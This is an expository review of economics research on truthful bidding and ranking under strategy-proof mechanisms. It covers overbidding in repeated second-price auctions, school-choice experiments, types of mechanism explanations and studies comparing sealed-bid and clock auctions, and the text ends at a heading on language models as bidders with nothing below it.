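# Truthful reporting in repeated auctions and allocation mechanisms: human biases and the effect of explanations

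## Truthful reporting, repeated rounds and kinds of explanation

In economics, a mechanism is a fixed rule that turns people's reports into an allocation and, in some cases, payments. The organiser needs these reports because only the participants know what they want. In an auction, bidders submit bids, and the rule picks a winner and a price. In the clearinghouse that matches graduates of American medical schools to their first hospital jobs, applicants and hospitals submit ranked lists, and a computer uses them to produce the match. Many cities assign children to schools in much the same way.

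People who are asked what they want may misreport it to get a better outcome. A parent may leave a favourite school off the list because it looks out of reach, and a bidder may name less than she would pay. For several common problems, economists have found rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, but people still misreport under these rules. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, reviewed the research on assigning students to schools and found that misreporting in laboratory markets had persisted despite advice, training and practice.

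### What a strategy-proof rule guarantees

A truthful report is a bid equal to the most one would pay for the thing on sale (one's value for it), or a ranking in one's real order of preference. A dominant strategy is an action that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. Under such a mechanism, an untruthful report never does better than a truthful one, though many do equally well.

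The standard example is the second-price auction. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It is also called the Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961, though stamp sellers had been using it since at least 1893.

Suppose a bidder has value *v* and the highest of the other bids is *m*, which the bidder does not know and cannot change. The bidder gains *v* − *m* by winning and paying *m*, and gains zero by losing. The bid only determines whether the bidder wins. Winning is better when *m* is below *v*, and losing is better when *m* is above *v*. A bid of exactly *v* wins in the first case and loses in the second, so it gives the better result in both. If *m* equals *v*, winning and losing are both worth zero.

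Suppose the item is worth 50 to the bidder. If the bidder bids 60 and the best rival bid is 55, the bidder wins, pays 55 and ends up 5 worse off. A truthful bid of 50 would have lost the auction and cost nothing. If the bidder bids 45 and the best rival bid is 47, the bidder loses the auction and forgoes a gain of 3, since a bid of 50 would have won at a price of 47. Bids of 45, 50 and 60 would all win at a price of 30 if the best rival bid were 30, and all lose if it were 70.

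Those last two cases are the common ones, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Always bidding 60 instead of the true value of 50 then causes a loss in one round out of ten. That loss averages 5, or 0.5 per round overall. Truthful bidding earns an average of 12.5 per round, while the overbidder earns 12 and wins more often. Such a small difference is hard to detect from results alone, which is one reason the persistent overbidding found in experiments is not surprising.

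The argument is also harder to work out on one's own than it looks once written down. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) attributes the difficulty to having to think case by case about bids one cannot observe. A bidder who skips that step notices only that a higher bid raises the chance of winning. An ascending auction, in which the price climbs and bidders drop out until one is left, does not require comparing cases. At a price of 30, a bidder with value 50 can quit and get zero for certain, or stay in, planning to quit at 50, and get zero or better.

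Li calls this stricter property obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism has it if, at each choice, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of deviating. The sealed-bid version lacks this property because a truthful bid of 50 may lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 60 may win at a price of 10 and earn 40.

In one of Li's laboratory experiments, four players took turns, in random order, picking from four prizes, and 93 per cent of games ended as truthful play predicts. When players instead submitted ranked lists and the same procedure was run on them, the figure fell to 64 per cent. Both versions are strategy-proof, but only the turn-taking one is obviously strategy-proof.

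### Three ways a report can depart from the truth

In the simplest departure from truthful reporting, a person knows what the prize is worth to them but misunderstands the rule and wrongly believes that some other report will do better. The bid of 60 above is an example. Rees-Jones and Shorrer list many possible causes, including failure to think through the contingencies, rules of thumb carried over from other settings, and overconfidence. They note that the field has not settled on any of them.

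Earlier prices can also change the valuation itself. A bidder who would have valued the prize at 50 might see it sell for around 70 several times, come to feel that it is worth 65, and sincerely bid 65. Economists call this drift towards earlier prices "shaping", and they count it as a bias when those prices carried no relevant information. Explaining the auction rule more clearly would not prevent the drift, because the bidder has not misunderstood the rule.

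Finally, an untruthful report may be a sound strategy under a rule that rewards misreporting. A well-known example is the immediate acceptance mechanism, which Boston used for years to assign children to schools. Each school fills its seats first from the children who ranked it first, and those seats are final. Suppose a child prefers school A to B and B to C, and A is heavily oversubscribed. If the parent ranks A first and A rejects the child, B may already be full, which leaves C. Ranking B first may secure a seat there, so a parent who does this has not made an error.

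Deferred acceptance, the procedure economists usually recommend instead, removes the reason for doing this. Applicants propose to schools in the order they listed them. Each school tentatively holds the best proposals so far, and a later applicant with higher priority can still displace an earlier one. A child whom A turns away therefore has the same claim to a place at B as if the child had listed B first.

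Even organisers confuse the two situations. Li recounts that the medical residency match once told applicants that truthful ranking was in their interest while using hospital-proposing deferred acceptance, which is not strategy-proof for applicants. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes that both were honest errors, but an applicant or advertiser who distrusted these claims would have been right.

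Limits on list length create a partial case of the same kind. A family that may list only five schools has to choose those five strategically, and it may be wise to include a safe option. The family should still rank the five in its true order of preference, as Rees-Jones and Shorrer explain, and researchers who speak of truthful reporting under such limits usually mean this ranking.

### Why repetition can change the problem

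The argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction compares gains within a single auction and assumes that the bid affects nothing afterwards. If a bid in one round does not affect the rules or other people's behaviour in the next, the argument applies to each round and truthful bidding remains best throughout.

When rounds are linked, truthful bidding may not be the best strategy, even if each auction taken alone gives no reason to bid below one's value. Suppose the bidder with value 50 faces a single rival who always bids 20, and the seller sets tomorrow's minimum price at nine-tenths of today's highest bid. If the bidder bids 50 today, she wins at 20 and gains 30, but tomorrow's minimum rises to 45, so she gains only 5 tomorrow, for a total of 35. If she bids 30 today, she still wins at 20 and gains 30, but tomorrow's minimum is only 27, so she gains 23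 tomorrow, for a total of 53.

So reports that drift away from the truth over many rounds point to error or a shifting valuation if the rounds are separate, but may be a sign that people have understood the situation well if the rounds are linked.

### How an experimenter can see a misreport

Outside the laboratory, only the bidder knows what the prize is worth to them, so an observer can't tell whether a bid of 60 reflects a value of 50 or 60. Experimenters solve this problem with induced values, a method that Li illustrates with the auction experiments of Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987). The experimenter tells each participant how many dollars a fictitious prize is worth to them, and pays the winner that amount minus the price. The experimenter therefore knows each participant's value and can measure how far the bid differs from it.

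The same method works for rankings. Chen and Sönmez (2006), whose design most later school-choice experiments copied, told participants that they would earn $16 for a place at one school, $13 at another, and so on down to $2 at the seventh. Anyone who ranked the schools in a different order had misreported. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that 14 to 28 per cent of participants were truthful under immediate acceptance, 56 to 72 per cent under deferred acceptance, and 43 to 50 per cent under top trading cycles, in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools. The low rate under immediate acceptance is expected because that rule rewards strategy, but the misreports under the other two rules are puzzling because both are strategy-proof.

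Field data rarely allow this. Exceptions include some centralised admissions systems in which applicants rank the same degree programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Li cites studies from Israel and Hungary in which some students ranked the version without the scholarship above the one with it.

Induced values determine what participants earn, but not how they feel about the result. *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness* (Meisner, 2021) models people who dislike rejection and enjoy getting what they declared to be their favourite. For them, ranking an attainable school first can be the best choice even under a strategy-proof rule, and Meisner shows that misreports can persist however small this part of their motivation is. Some of the misreports that experimenters score as errors may reflect such preferences. Assigned values also leave little room for valuations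 to drift, so researchers interested in shaping need goods whose worth people have to judge for themselves.

A truthful report also does not prove that a participant understood the rule. In an experiment that Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe, Guillen and Veszteg (2021) reversed two matching mechanisms so that the dominant strategy was to submit one's ranking in reverse order. The share of participants playing the dominant strategy fell from 68 to 16 per cent under deferred acceptance, and from 46 to 26 per cent under top trading cycles. Reversal should have made little difference if participants had been working out their incentives, so many of the truthful participants in ordinary experiments have probably just copied the ranking they were given.

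Researchers can test a mechanism's incentives separately from the mechanism itself. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, distinguish indirect tests, which examine behaviour inside a mechanism, from direct tests, which examine how people respond to its incentives. Their example is the payment schemes that researchers use to get people to state their beliefs honestly, the most popular of which discourage honesty.

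### Kinds of explanation

"Explaining the mechanism" can mean several things. For a bidder with value 50 in a second-price auction, the explanation might run as follows.

| Kind of explanation | What the bidder might read |
|---|---|
| How the outcome is computed | We sort the bids, give the prize to the highest bidder and charge the second-highest bid. |
| The property that truth is safe | Your bid settles whether you win. It has no effect on the price you would pay. |
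| Direct advice | Bid exactly what the prize is worth to you. |
| Payoff information | If you bid 60 and the best rival bid is 55, you lose 5. |
| Justification after the fact | You did not get the prize because someone else was willing to pay more for it. |

Most experiments explain how the mechanism computes the outcome. A game theorist could derive everything else from that explanation, but participants have to do so themselves. Stating the safety property gives them the key step of the derivation. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) introduced the idea of descriptions that expose strategy-proofness in this way. One form is the menu description, which tells participants that other people's reports determine the set of outcomes available to them, and that they will get the outcome they ranked highest in that set.

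*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) contains a shorter variant, the "outcome safety" description. For deferred acceptance, it states that a rejection from one school does not hurt a student's chances at the next. The subjects were software agents built on large language models, so the paper provides a clear example of the wording but no evidence about people.

People can follow direct advice without reasoning about the mechanism, but they have to trust the advice, and the histories of the residency match and of Google's auctions give them some reason not to. The organisers of Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes went beyond advice and gave participants a public lecture demonstrating that their mechanism was strategy-proof, but according to Li, some clearly remained unconvinced. Li adds that few laboratory experiments have studied advice, possibly because researchers worry that participants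 will do what the experimenter seems to want.

The few results on advice under top trading cycles conflict. Guillen and Hing (2014) found that third-party advice lowered the rate of truthful reporting, whether the advice was right or wrong. Guillen and Hakimov (2018), who used the mechanism to allocate topics in a class, found that plainly telling students to be truthful raised the rate, and that adding a description of how the mechanism worked lowered it. Rees-Jones and Shorrer suggest that wording may explain the conflict, since the advice in the later study was more explicit that truthful reporting could not do worse than misreporting. On this evidence, describing how a mechanism works can lower truthful reporting even when people also get good advice, so pooling the kinds of explanation would hide their different effects.

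Payoff information lets participants draw their own conclusions and gives them facts that ordinary feedback seldom provides. A bidder could play many rounds without facing a rival bid between 50 and 60, but a payoff table shows that case from the start. Justification comes after the participant has submitted a report, so it can only affect later reports, if there are any.

### The 2022 survey and the studies behind it

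Computer scientists have mostly worked on justification. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) survey this work in *Explainability in Mechanism Design*. They observe that truthful reporting is the best response in most mechanisms, but warn that repeated interaction may leave people prone to their own biases, which explanations might help to reduce. They also call it an interesting hypothesis that some kinds of explanation could bring people closer to the rational agents of theory, and propose that researchers investigate which kinds.

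The claim about repetition is plausible, but the survey has no data on how reports change from round to round. It discusses other biases. Voters abandon their favourite for whoever leads a pre-election poll, even when that candidate is the worst choice for them, and many people are fond of plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins.

The studies in the survey could not have tested the hypothesis either. The survey's main table lists 19 works on voting, rent division, scheduling, team formation and similar problems, and none concerns an auction. Seven include studies with human users, and these mostly measured satisfaction or perceived fairness.

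Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, who also wrote the survey, ran one of the seven studies. In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022), they showed 465 online participants the result of a vote among 29 voters over three brands of cereal. Each participant was assigned a ranking of the brands and paid a bonus that depended on which one won. The winner was never the participant's first choice. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw reasons written by other people, and some saw reasons that a program had generated from standard criteria for voting rules, such as how the winner did in head-to-head comparisons.

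Both sets of reasons raised average satisfaction and acceptance, closing 13 to 22 per cent of the gap between the unexplained scores and a perfect 5. The effect was larger when the winner was the participant's last choice. In the two votes where the winner had the most first places but led on none of the other criteria, explanations did not raise satisfaction. These results help show how people react to unwelcome outcomes from a voting system, but the participants never cast a ballot, so they could not choose whether to report their preferences truthfully.

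Nizri, Hazon and Azaria (2022), in *Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation (Student Abstract)*, explained divisions based on the Shapley value, a formula for dividing joint earnings according to what each member contributes. They split a complicated case into simple ones whose fairness is easy to see, and their 210 participants judged the division fairer than participants given a standard explanation did. A larger experiment with 630 people, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, gave the same result. Pozanco and colleagues, in *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022), tested automatic explanations of unmet requests in work schedules at the bank J.P. Morgan. Employees preferred these to explanations that people had written, but the researchers left for future work whether explanations made employees happier with their schedules.

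One experiment, reported in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), collected real reports from 71 people in 23 groups, who used a public fair-division website to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person privately entered points for the items, saw the allocation and rated its fairness. The researchers waited until after these ratings to explain the algorithm's fairness standards and show everyone's points beside the result.

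Lee and colleagues report that participants rated their own share at 5.38 out of 7 before any explanation. Explaining the standards did not by itself raise perceived fairness, and showing everyone's points raised it for some people and lowered it for others. The survey by Suryanarayana and colleagues summarises this mixed outcome as a change from perceived unfairness to perceived fairness.

Part of the drop came from people learning how others had reported. The display showed that some people had spread their points over many items while others had concentrated them on one or two, and one participant objected that a difference in strategy should not affect the result so much. The experiment ended after a single division. If the groups had divided a second batch, people would have known how others in their group filled in the form and might well have changed their own entries, but nobody has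 measured in which direction.

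## Second-price auctions played many times

In the usual experiment on repeated second-price auctions, participants draw a new value each round and their bids do not change the rules of later rounds, so truthful bidding is an equally good strategy in every round. Most people begin by bidding below their value. Within a few rounds many of them bid above it, and in the plain sealed-bid auction they tend to keep doing so.

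### Overbidding in the laboratory

Later work starts from an experiment by Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*. (Values are "affiliated" when they tend to be high or low together.) The experimenters randomly assigned people to second-price sealed-bid or ascending auctions, and each person played the same format 30 times. In both formats, truthful bidding would have set the price at the second-highest value. Li reports that 76 per cent of the ascending auctions ended at that price, compared with no more than 20 per cent of the sealed-bid auctions. Sealed-bid prices averaged about 11 per cent above the truthful level and were still above it after 30 rounds.

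Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked more closely at individual bids. Their participants, business and economics students at the University of Houston, drew values spread evenly between $0 and $28.30 and bid in markets of five or ten people. Each started with $10 to cover losses and had to stop bidding if their balance fell below zero. After every auction, the experimenters showed everyone all the bids from highest to lowest, along with each bidder's value. Even with this feedback, which few real auctions match, most bids were too high.

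| Market size | Bids above value | Bids within five cents of value | Bids below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bidders | 67.2% | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| Ten bidders | 57.9% | 32.5% | 9.6% |

The students adjusted their bids in the right direction under other payment rules, so carelessness does not explain why they missed the simpler answer in the second-price auction. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid and has to bid below value to make any profit, about 90 per cent of bids were below value. Kagel and Levin also invented a third-price auction, used only in the laboratory, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. Bidding a little above value is sensible there, because the extra wins mostly come at prices below the bidder's value. With five bidders, the standard prediction for people who are neutral towards risk is a bid one-third above value, so someone with a value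 of $15 should bid $20. Between 85 and 90 per cent of bids in the third-price auctions were above value.

Participants did not learn to bid truthfully with practice either. Only 2 of 21 bid exactly their value in each of the last five or more rounds. Kagel and Levin also looked for people who lost money once and then bid truthfully for the rest of the session, but found none. Some experiments from the early 1980s had reported that bids converged to bidders' values, but their rules prohibited bids above value.

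Economists who reanalyzed these data in 2010 found that the auctions became more efficient over the rounds, meaning that the prize went more reliably to the people who valued it most. Overbids were as frequent as before, but their size had become more uniform. Suppose two bidders value the prize at $20 and $19. If both overbid by $1, the first bidder still wins, but if only the second overbids, by $3, the prize goes to the person who values it less. The participants seem to have learned to bid like one another, which improved efficiency even though they were still bidding untruthfully. Someone who looked only at who won would wrongly conclude that practice had taught them to bid truthfully.

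*Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) lists eleven experiments in which people began by underbidding. It quotes the economist Ronald Harstad, who observed that most participants in the 1987 data bid below their values at first, then became more aggressive and quickly passed the truthful bid. Repetition therefore corrects the initial underbidding but leads to overbidding, which also appears in newer experiments. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (Ke, Kubitz and Liu, 2026), people decided whether to pay to enter a second-price auction, and those who entered still overbid on average.

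### Why losses teach so little

A bidder with value 50 might always bid 60 against four rivals, each of whose bids is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. All four rivals bid below 60 with probability 0.6⁴ (0.1296) and below 50 with probability 0.5⁴ (0.0625), so the highest rival bid lies between 50 and 60 in about 6.7 per cent of rounds. The overbid changes the result only in these rounds, when the bidder wins but pays more than 50. The loss averages about 5.5 in these rounds, or 0.37 across all rounds.

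In the other 93 per cent of rounds, a bid of 60 has the same result as a bid of 50. Usually the bidder loses and pays nothing. In about 6 per cent of rounds she wins at a price below 50 and makes a profit, which looks like a reward for bidding high. Overall she wins twice as often as she would with truthful bids.

Truthful bidding with a value of 50 earns about 0.63 per round against four such rivals, and the overbid reduces that by more than half. But gains and losses are both so rare that a bidder couldn't learn this from a short run of results. In 30 rounds like this one, the overbidder should expect two losses, and she has a one-in-eight chance of having none.

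Typical overbids are also smaller than 10. The average in Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions was a little over $1, or about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A bidder with value 50 who bids 54 against the same four rivals loses money in 2.3 per cent of rounds, and the average loss in those rounds is only about 2. Roughly half of such bidders would play 30 rounds without a loss.

Kagel and Levin observed losses about as rarely. With five bidders, winners lost money about a quarter of the time, so the average participant lost money in 5 per cent of rounds. With ten bidders, the average participant did so in 2.6 per cent. Kagel and Levin suggest that people start out believing that a higher bid improves their chances at little cost, and that most rounds seem to confirm this.

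Underbidding is easier to notice than overbidding. A person with value 50 who bids 40 and sees that the winning bid was 45 knows that she missed a gain of 5. This may be why early underbidding fades and overbidding does not. People probably do learn something from losing money by overbidding, since later laboratory studies found less overbidding among those who had already done so. Kagel and Levin did not find this effect, but they had only 21 second-price bidders, few of whom can have lost money often.

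### Competing explanations

Weak feedback explains why people don't abandon overbidding. It doesn't explain why they take it up.

Kagel and Levin reject the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning. If winning were worth an extra $1 to someone, whatever the prize, then bidding $1 above the assigned value would not be a mistake. But they note that overbidding dies out after a few rounds of an ascending auction, where winning should be just as enjoyable. The idea could still hold if people enjoy winning sealed-bid auctions more, perhaps because of the surprise, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they do.

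Spite is another possible explanation for overbidding. A bidder who expects to lose can raise her bid so that the winner has to pay more. People with low values can do this with the least risk of winning by accident, so if spite were the cause, they should overbid the most. In Kagel and Levin's data, however, participants overbid by about the same amount at every value. The ascending auction is also evidence against spite, since a spiteful bidder there can see that rivals are still in and push the price up. Both arguments are indirect, though, and mild spite that raised all bids equally would be hard to distinguish from a fixed markup.

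The 1987 experimenters suspected instead that people understand that a higher bid wins more often but underestimate what the extra wins will cost. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2017) turned this into a model. Suppose a bidder with value *x* bids *b*, which is above *x*, and wins at a price between the two. The price in such cases averages (*b* + *x*)/2, but she believes it averages γ(*b* + *x*)/2, where γ is at most 1. With a value of 50, a bid of 60 and γ of 0.95, she expects to pay about 52 on average in these cases but actually pays 55, so she expects an average loss of a little over 2 when it is 5. If γ equals 1, she estimates the price correctly and bids truthfully, even though she has never noticed that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

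To test the model, Georganas and colleagues had participants at Ohio State University play 60 paid auctions against two or five rivals, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. In each session, the experimenters multiplied losses by 0.1 for one block of about 20 rounds, by 1 for another and by 20 for another, and they told everyone the current multiplier. A truthful bidder never makes a loss, so the multiplier does not change the dominant strategy, and anyone who understood the auction rule would have ignored the multiplier.

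Participants responded to the loss multiplier. In the three-bidder sessions that began with ordinary losses, bids averaged 2.8 above value. The average overbid rose to 7.5 when the multiplier fell to 0.1, and dropped to 1.1 when it rose to 20. Bids changed as soon as the multiplier did, before anyone could have experienced its effect. Earlier losses can't have caused the change in any case, because overbidders lost money in only 5.8 per cent of auctions while the multiplier was 1 or lower, and the median loss was ten cents.

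So people do take losses into account, and they overbid less when losses count more. Pleasure in winning would also produce this pattern, but with much larger changes. Someone who gets an extra 2.8 from winning should bid 2.8 above value when losses count once, 28 above when they count a tenth and 0.14 above when they count 20 times. The observed overbids in the last two cases were 7.5 and 1.1. Georganas and colleagues compared their model with several others and found that it fitted the changes better than most. The experiment seems to be strong evidence against the idea that people know the dominant strategy and choose to depart from it slightly, and weaker evidence for one particular account of their optimism.

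High stakes did not help beginners understand the auction, either. In the three sessions that started with the multiplier at 20, ten people went bankrupt, nine of them in the first ten rounds.

The remaining explanation is that people may overlook the hypothetical cases that matter. To see that 60 is a bad bid, someone who values the item at 50 has to consider only the cases where 60 would win and 50 would not. Kagel and Levin doubt that people naturally think to do this. Overlooking these cases may be the same mistake that Georganas and colleagues describe, since a person who never singles them out will average their losses in with many harmless rounds and conclude that the losses are small.

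If the difficulty lies in the reasoning, people who are good at abstract reasoning should overbid less. An experiment with 118 students at the Technische Universität Berlin supports this. The students took Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test, and then bid against each other in pairs. Among those who began with second-price auctions, the lower-scoring group bid above value more than half the time, about twice as often as the higher-scoring group. The higher scorers' most common bid was the truthful one. The lower scorers got worse with practice, bidding about 4 above value on average in their first ten auctions and about 8 above it in the next ten, although they learned the rival's bid and the price after every round.

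### Experience gained elsewhere

Thirty laboratory rounds give students little experience compared with people who trade in auctions regularly. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011), in *Behavior in second-price auctions by highly experienced eBay buyers and sellers*, therefore recruited people who had taken part in a great many eBay auctions and had them bid online in sealed-bid second-price auctions with induced values. On eBay, a bidder can enter a maximum and let the site bid up to it, so the price depends mainly on the second-highest maximum. Experienced eBay users were thus probably more likely than most people to have learned how to bid in a second-price auction.

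After years of trading, the traders were no more likely to overbid than to underbid, unlike students, but they still tended not to bid their values. Revenue was close to what truthful bidding would have produced, presumably because the errors in the two directions offset each other. Efficiency was well below that of earlier laboratory experiments, which fits the 2010 finding about the Houston students. Overbids of similar size preserve the ranking of bidders, while errors in both directions change it.

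Practice in first-price auctions can reduce overbidding in second-price auctions more than practice in second-price auctions does. Half of the Berlin students played 20 first-price auctions before their 20 second-price auctions. A high bid in a first-price auction costs the winner money every time, so players can easily see the harm in bidding too high. Among the lower scorers, this practice cut the frequency of overbidding by about 20 percentage points, and most of their second-price bids were then truthful. The share who never overbid rose from 18 to 46 per cent. The practice had little effect on the higher scorers.

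The lower scorers probably had not understood the second-price rule. In their first ten second-price auctions they bid about 3.5 below value on average, and their bids rose to value over the next ten. Someone who understood the rule would have had no reason to start low. They had more likely carried over a rule of thumb, "don't bid too high", which is right for first-price auctions and happened to cancel their usual error in second-price ones. Carrying over habits can also do harm. Higher scorers who played the second-price auctions first then bid too close to their values in the first-price auctions and earned less.

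Practice with an ascending auction also helps. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch note that Harstad (2000) found in an experiment that the benefit partly carried over to sealed bids.

The best recent evidence from outside the laboratory that bidders can shed a bias comes from auctions in which the winner pays their own bid. *Round Bidding in Auctions* (van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent, 2025) uses data from 678,449 auctions on Vakantie Veilingen, a Dutch website that sells tickets, treatments and small consumer goods. Bids must be in whole euros, so an even spread would make 20 per cent of them multiples of five, but 31 per cent were. The site sells the same items repeatedly, and among winning bids for identical goods, multiples of five averaged a euro or more above the others. The paper estimates that about a fifth of bidders favour round numbers and that this costs them nearly 10 per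 cent of their expected gain.

The researchers then followed people who had taken part in at least ten auctions. With experience, these bidders made fewer round bids and their winning bids fell. The site's auctions are open and ascending, but most are decided in the last five seconds, when nobody has time to respond, so van Oldeniel and colleagues treat that final stage as a first-price sealed-bid auction. A winner who bids €30 when €27 would have won pays an extra €3. Bidders in second-price auctions mostly don't get such direct feedback, so the result is consistent with the idea that a lack of feedback makes it hard to learn to bid well in them. It does not show that overbidding in second-price auctions would fade in the field. The researchers also could not observe what an item was worth to each bidder, so they could not tell whether people learned to bid optimally.

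### Obvious strategy-proofness and the rising clock

The ascending auction is the format in which people have repeatedly bid correctly. The price usually rises in small steps on a "clock", a number shown on a screen, and a bidder who drops out cannot return. Choosing the price at which to drop out is the same decision as choosing a sealed bid in a second-price auction, except that bidders get some information about when rivals drop out. Standard theory therefore gives no reason for people to behave differently in the two formats.

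Li's obvious strategy-proofness requires the worst result of staying truthful to be at least as good as the best result of deviating. The sealed-bid auction fails this test, but the clock auction passes it at every price, including prices above the bidder's value, where leaving gives zero and staying can only give zero or a loss.

Li reports that, among auctions that give the prize to whoever values it most and charge only the winner, only the ascending auction meets this requirement. He also proved that a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof exactly when a participant can see that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy from a partial description of the mechanism: what she may be asked, how she may answer, and which outcomes could follow. She does not need to know how the outcome depends on what other people do.

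Li's example is an auction, completed in 2017, in which the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the spectrum for wireless internet. The Commission made each station an offer and lowered it step by step until the station either quit or sold. To decide which stations could share a channel, the Commission had to solve a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts. Most bidders could not check this computation, but they did not need to, because a station could see that it should stay while the offer was above what its licence was worth to it and quit when the offer fell below that.

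In 2017 Li published a larger version of the 1987 comparison and confirmed that people bid much closer to their values in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid one, bidders watch the price rise, decide while it is rising, and see rivals drop out. According to the theory, only deciding while the price rises should matter. Li's experiment changed all three at once, so it could not show which of them mattered.

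### Taking the clock apart

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's experiment in Berlin, using a translation of his instructions and the same random numbers, and added formats between his sealed-bid and clock auctions. In some of these, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock replay the auction. As the price rose on the screen, the computer dropped each bidder out at the bid they had submitted. Bidders could not act during the replay, so it only gave them feedback.

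| Format | When people decide | What they watch | Obviously strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sealed bid | Before the auction | Results only | No |
| Sealed bid, blind replay | Before the auction | Rising price, drop-outs hidden | No |
| Sealed bid, full replay | Before the auction | Rising price, drop-outs shown | No |
| Blind live clock | As the price rises | Rising price, drop-outs hidden | Yes |
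| Full live clock | As the price rises | Rising price, drop-outs shown | Yes |

The paper's text gives 66 to 72 people per format, but its breakdown of the sample lists 64 for each of the live clocks. Each person saw only one format and played 20 auctions in randomly formed groups of four. Each person's value for the prize was the sum of an amount common to the group, between €10 and €110, and a personal amount of up to €20, so values within a group were similar. There were no worked examples or practice rounds. Every auction counted towards the payment, which averaged €24 in total. After each auction, people in all five formats saw everyone's bids or exit prices, their own profit and the winner's profit.

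The researchers measured error as the average absolute difference between bid and value. They left out winning bids because a live clock auction stops before the winner reveals when they would have quit.

From the fourth round of the standard auctions onwards, people bid much closer to their values on the full live clock than in the plain sealed-bid auction. Adding the blind replay to sealed bids accounted for about half of that difference. Moving from the blind replay to the blind live clock, the step that makes the dominant strategy obvious in Li's sense, accounted for another 12 per cent and was not statistically significant. Showing drop-outs on the live clock accounted for the rest, almost 40 per cent. The replay and the display of drop-outs had the larger effects, although both should be irrelevant.

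The replay mainly stopped people from learning to overbid. In all five formats, participants started by underbidding, and their errors became smaller with practice. In the plain sealed-bid auction, however, they began to overbid, until around 40 per cent of bids exceeded value by more than €1. That share stayed below 20 per cent in every other format. By the tenth round, the average size of the error no longer differed significantly between the plain auction and the blind replay, but its direction did. Overbids were three times as common as underbids in the plain auction, while underbids were about twice as common as overbids with the blind replay.

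Watching the replay, rather than reading about it, seems to have improved people's bidding. People in the replay formats had read instructions that told them about the clock, yet in the first round, before they had seen it run, they bid no better than people in the plain sealed-bid auction. They improved once they had watched it. No one told them that truthful bidding was best or why. The replay just showed them, as the price rose, how the result had come about.

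To find out how this changed people's thinking, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch fitted a statistical model of choice to the bids. Bidders in the plain auction looked as if they were comparing whole bids by expected profit. Those who had seen a clock, live or replayed, looked as if they were working upwards from a low price and deciding at each step whether to continue. Someone who works upwards and sometimes stops by mistake will tend to stop too early, which would explain the remaining underbids. In all formats, people avoided underbidding more than the money at stake would explain, but they didn't show the same extra caution about overbidding, so even on the live clock they had not fully understood that bidding above value is a mistake.

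Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch call the effect of live drop-outs puzzling. One possible clue is that, on the full live clock, people whose rival had dropped out within €2 of their own value in the previous auction made errors about €1.55 smaller in the next one. Perhaps seeing a rival leave near their own value makes people think about what staying in would have meant. The researchers had this idea only after seeing the data, and the pattern did not appear in the other formats.

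The 12 per cent attributed to live bidding also depends on the order of the steps. If drop-outs are added to the replay first, that step accounts for about 25 per cent of the total difference, though it was not significant on its own, and live bidding accounts for roughly another 25 per cent. Over the first ten rounds, people on the full live clock did significantly better than people with the full replay, even after the researchers allowed for replay bidders seeing their first clock one round late. When the researchers pooled the formats, they had to allow for two rounds to remove the difference. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that live bidding makes no difference. The blind formats still provide the fairer test of Li's theory, because bidders who see drop-outs live can react to them, which gives them options that sealed bidders lack.

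In the first round, errors averaged €6 to €10 on the live clocks and €12 to €15 in the three sealed-bid formats, as one would expect if obviousness helps. The advantage was short-lived. By the second round, people who had watched one replay made smaller errors than the live-clock bidders had made in the first, and by the third, even the plain sealed bidders did slightly better than that.

The first-round result might come from familiarity, since most people have seen an ascending auction, at least in a film. To address this objection, Li followed his ten standard auctions with ten unfamiliar ones, and the Berlin experiment did the same. In the unfamiliar auctions, the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random margin of up to €3, which participants learned only afterwards. The live clocks had no advantage even in the first of these auctions. This seems to count against the theory,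 but participants had already practised a closely related format for ten rounds, and Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch concede that the design is not well suited to settling the question.

How much the first round matters depends on the use. A family choosing a school may take part only once, so a replay afterwards wouldn't help them. A format that works without practice is very useful to such people, and Li's theory did best in the first round, before bidders had any practice. An online marketplace with regular customers could instead keep sealed bids, which are convenient, and show each bidder a replay afterwards. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also suggest letting newcomers rehearse against robots, which might give even one-time participants the benefit of having seen the clock.

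### Language models as bidders

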